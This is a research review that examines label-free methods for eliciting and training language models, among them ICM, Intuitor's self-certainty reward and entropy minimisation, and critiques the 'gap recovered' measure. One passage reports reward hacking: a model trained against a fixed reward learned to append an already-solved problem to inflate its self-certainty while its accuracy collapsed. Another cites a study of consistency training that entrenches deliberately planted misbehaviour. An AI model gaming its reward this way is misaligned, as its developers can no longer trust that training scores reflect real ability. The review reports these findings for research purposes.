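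Accuracy also gives no credit for declining to answer. A commenter under the ICM announcement argued that papers on elicitation should report calibration, meaning whether claims that a model rates 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. In the commenter's own weak-to-strong experiments on reward modelling, plain fine-tuning produced poor calibration. A respondent argued that accurate elicitation would be valuable even without calibration. Developers already choose a classifier's cut-off based on how many false alarms they can tolerate, then test how many real cases it catches. The respondent also suggested getting forecasts from an uncalibrated method by asking it to judge claims such as "the probability of X happening is between 0.4 and 0.5".

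That suggestion turns a question about confidence back into true-or-false claims, which suits the existing methods. But grading one of those claims requires knowing the right probability, and a single outcome shows only whether the event happened. Judging the method's probabilities would take many forecasts. The relative-confidence measure that Canavan and colleagues introduced scores something close to abstention, but only because they put the unanswerable political claims into the dataset themselves.

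Knowledge that no grader has is even harder to score. The author-gender task partly addresses this problem, because its answer key did not depend on anyone's judgement of the posts. Forecasting has the same advantage, since later events eventually show which answers were right. Neither helps with conceptual research questions that no later event will settle.

These are serious omissions, but using the gap recovered as a measure did not cause all of them. Researchers need an answer key to grade any method, whatever they divide the score by, and answer keys are easiest to make for yes-or-no tasks. If the measure narrowed the field, we would expect researchers who started from another problem to have chosen different comparisons.

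### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Research on label-free reinforcement learning started from a different problem, which was how to train models to solve mathematics problems without using known solutions to decide which answers to reward. The model writes out its reasoning instead of judging a claim. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in May 2025, a month before the ICM paper, so it developed in parallel and did not adopt ICM.

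Their method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions for each next token are from an even spread over its whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token j the probability pⱼ, the value at one position is

−(1/V) Σⱼ log(V · pⱼ)

and the reward is the average over all the tokens in an answer. In an invented vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give 0, and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.32, although the favourite token is no more probable, because the formula strongly rewards ruling tokens out.

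Zhao and colleagues used an existing training algorithm called GRPO. The model writes seven answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely. The researchers compared three rewards using the same 7,500 training problems and settings: agreement with the gold answer, agreement with the most common answer among the model's own samples, and self-certainty.

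The scores below are percentages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The last column is calculated from them, with the untrained model as the floor and gold-answer training as the ceiling.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Gold answers | Most common answer | Self-certainty | Gap recovered by self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 78% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 74% |
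| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 37.7 | 40.3 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 8% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 | 171% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 | −750% |

The abstract claims that Intuitor matches training on gold answers in mathematics, but the paper's discussion of results describes it as slightly worse overall. It scored 2.4 points lower on MATH500, which is about the standard error on 500 questions, but the 3.4-point gap on GSM8K is probably a real loss. Rewarding agreement with the most common answer worked better for mathematics than Intuitor's self-certainty reward, and almost matched training on gold answers. It works only where a program can extract final answers and count the matches, so it would not help with an essay or a research plan, whereas self-certainty can be calculated for any text.

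The gap is least accurate for Intuitor's strongest result. After training only on mathematics, the model wrote programs much better than before, while gold-answer training made it slightly worse. This puts the ceiling (gold-answer training) below the floor (the model before training), so the largest gain on this benchmark comes out as −750%. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the scores themselves. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that they ran with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Intuitor's win rate was 7.1%, compared with 6.9% for gold-answer training and 3.7% before training.

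A very low floor can inflate the share of the gap that a method recovers. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced mostly repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts, and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Training raised this to 74.7% with gold answers and 71.1% with Intuitor, which uses self-certainty. Intuitor therefore recovered 95% of the gap, compared with 78% for the larger model, though it trailed training on gold answers by about the same margin in both cases (3.6 points for the smaller model). Much of the difference in recovery comes from the smaller model learning to produce an answer at all.

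Zhao and colleagues also used labels to find out when the method worked. After ten training steps, Intuitor's 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K, better than its final 79.2%. In another experiment, a fixed copy of the base model calculated the rewards. Around step 100, the model being trained learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Recalculating the rewards with the current model prevented this behavior in that experiment. Someone without labels might have noticed the sudden increase in length, but would not have seen the slight decline after step ten.

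Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues proposed a related reward in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025). Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The reward, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, is the negative sum of the entropy of every token, which favours short answers. An answer of 100 tokens with an entropy of 0.2 each scores −20, while a more certain answer of 300 tokens with an entropy of 0.1 each scores −30. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, training collapsed with this reward and with random rewards, but remained stable with Intuitor's self-certainty reward. Because they were testing a competing method in their own set-up, this is limited evidence about how well entropy minimisation can work.

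Wen and colleagues distinguish ICM from both methods by its scoring function and its range of tasks, since the reinforcement-learning studies focus on mathematics and code with particular Qwen models. However, Zhao and colleagues also reported gains on Llama and OLMo models. Their work counts against a strong version of the narrowing claim, because they scored free-form reasoning and found gains that gold answers had not produced. But they still used gold-answer training as their main comparison, and they trained almost entirely on mathematics, where answer keys are plentiful.

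### Moral judgement with an answer key

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to morality, where the correct answers are disputed. They kept Wen and colleagues' basic comparisons and added chat models prompted with human-labelled examples. Their main dataset was Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements from crowd workers, with claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." They used a random sample of 2,024 items because ICM takes a lot of computation.

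On this sample, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for all four base models. Zero-shot accuracy was barely above chance for Llama 8B and about 75% for Llama 70B. The Llama chat models scored about eight points higher than their base versions. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for every model except Llama 8B. On ETHICS, Mistral 7B showed the same uneven pattern as Llama 8B, gaining 29 points on everyday judgements but only 11 on utilitarian comparisons.

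The researchers conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. Their scores support the more modest claim that base models can predict crowd workers' moral judgements without being shown any. Norm Bank was released as a description of what participants thought, not as a standard of right and wrong. ETHICS uses English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and leaves out ambiguous items, keeping only those on which, for example, four out of five annotators agreed. Removing the disagreements made an answer key possible, so a model would gain almost nothing on this test from recognising that a dilemma is contested.

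This supports the narrowing claim better than any of the mathematics results do. Alizadeh and colleagues cite moral disagreement and cultural differences as reasons to avoid training on human labels. But the comparison they adopted scores a method by its agreement with human labels, so it could not show whether ICM handles that disagreement any better.

### Adopters in late 2026

Label-free methods have since become baselines for one another. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, from July 2026, compares its method with six others on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, training on the test questions without their answers. Most of the six use agreement among a model's own answers. The paper still measures a form of gap recovered, but the ceiling is the benefit of a teacher that has seen the gold answers. It tests how much of that benefit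 a teacher that has seen only the consensus can recover.

By October 2026, researchers were also asking whether rewarding average self-certainty keeps improving a model's reasoning, a natural question after Intuitor's GSM8K score declined. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines this question and proposes an alternative that compares answers at several levels of certainty and gives each one a yes-or-no reward, without extracting final answers or treating the most common one as correct. The paper reports gains over existing methods that use internal feedback. The rewards use no labels, but the researchers used validation accuracy to compare versions of the reward.

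*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, published by the UK's AI Security Institute) examines whether training a model to give similar outputs to related inputs strengthens its existing misbehaviour. It tested seven such methods on 108 models that had been deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave in controlled ways, and the effects varied significantly. A comparison with gold labels on GSM8K would not reveal stronger misbehaviour, because a model could become better at mathematics at the same time. Researchers can therefore test label-free training without using gold-label performance as a ceiling, if they know beforehand what is wrong with the model.

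### How the measure travelled

These studies resemble one another partly because the same people worked on them. Collin Burns led the work on CCS and on weak-to-strong generalisation, then co-authored the ICM paper. Peter Hase, whose study of easy and hard questions introduced the "supervision gap recovered" measure, also co-authored the ICM paper. Jan Leike worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, ICM and the automated researchers. Fabien Roger wrote the 2023 critique of CCS, became an author of the ICM paper when it was revised, and is an author of the cheap-method study and the stress tests.

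Several of the main tests of ICM come from people close to its development, who were likely to start from the same models and benchmarks. This overlap has practical benefits, since the ICM team could confirm the settings for the failed reruns, and it did not prevent criticism, as Roger's part in the two 2026 tests shows. But outside groups have supplied less of the evidence, and Alizadeh and colleagues kept most of the original comparisons.

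Shared authorship explains the gold-label ceiling less well than it explains the choice of datasets, the Llama models and the training sets of about 2,500 examples, on which the size of the gap depends. Two teams that shared no author with the CCS or ICM papers also used such a ceiling. The Google DeepMind team that criticised CCS used a supervised probe, and Zhao and colleagues, at Berkeley and Yale, trained on gold answers. Where an answer key exists, comparing a label-free method with the same method given the key is the obvious experiment.
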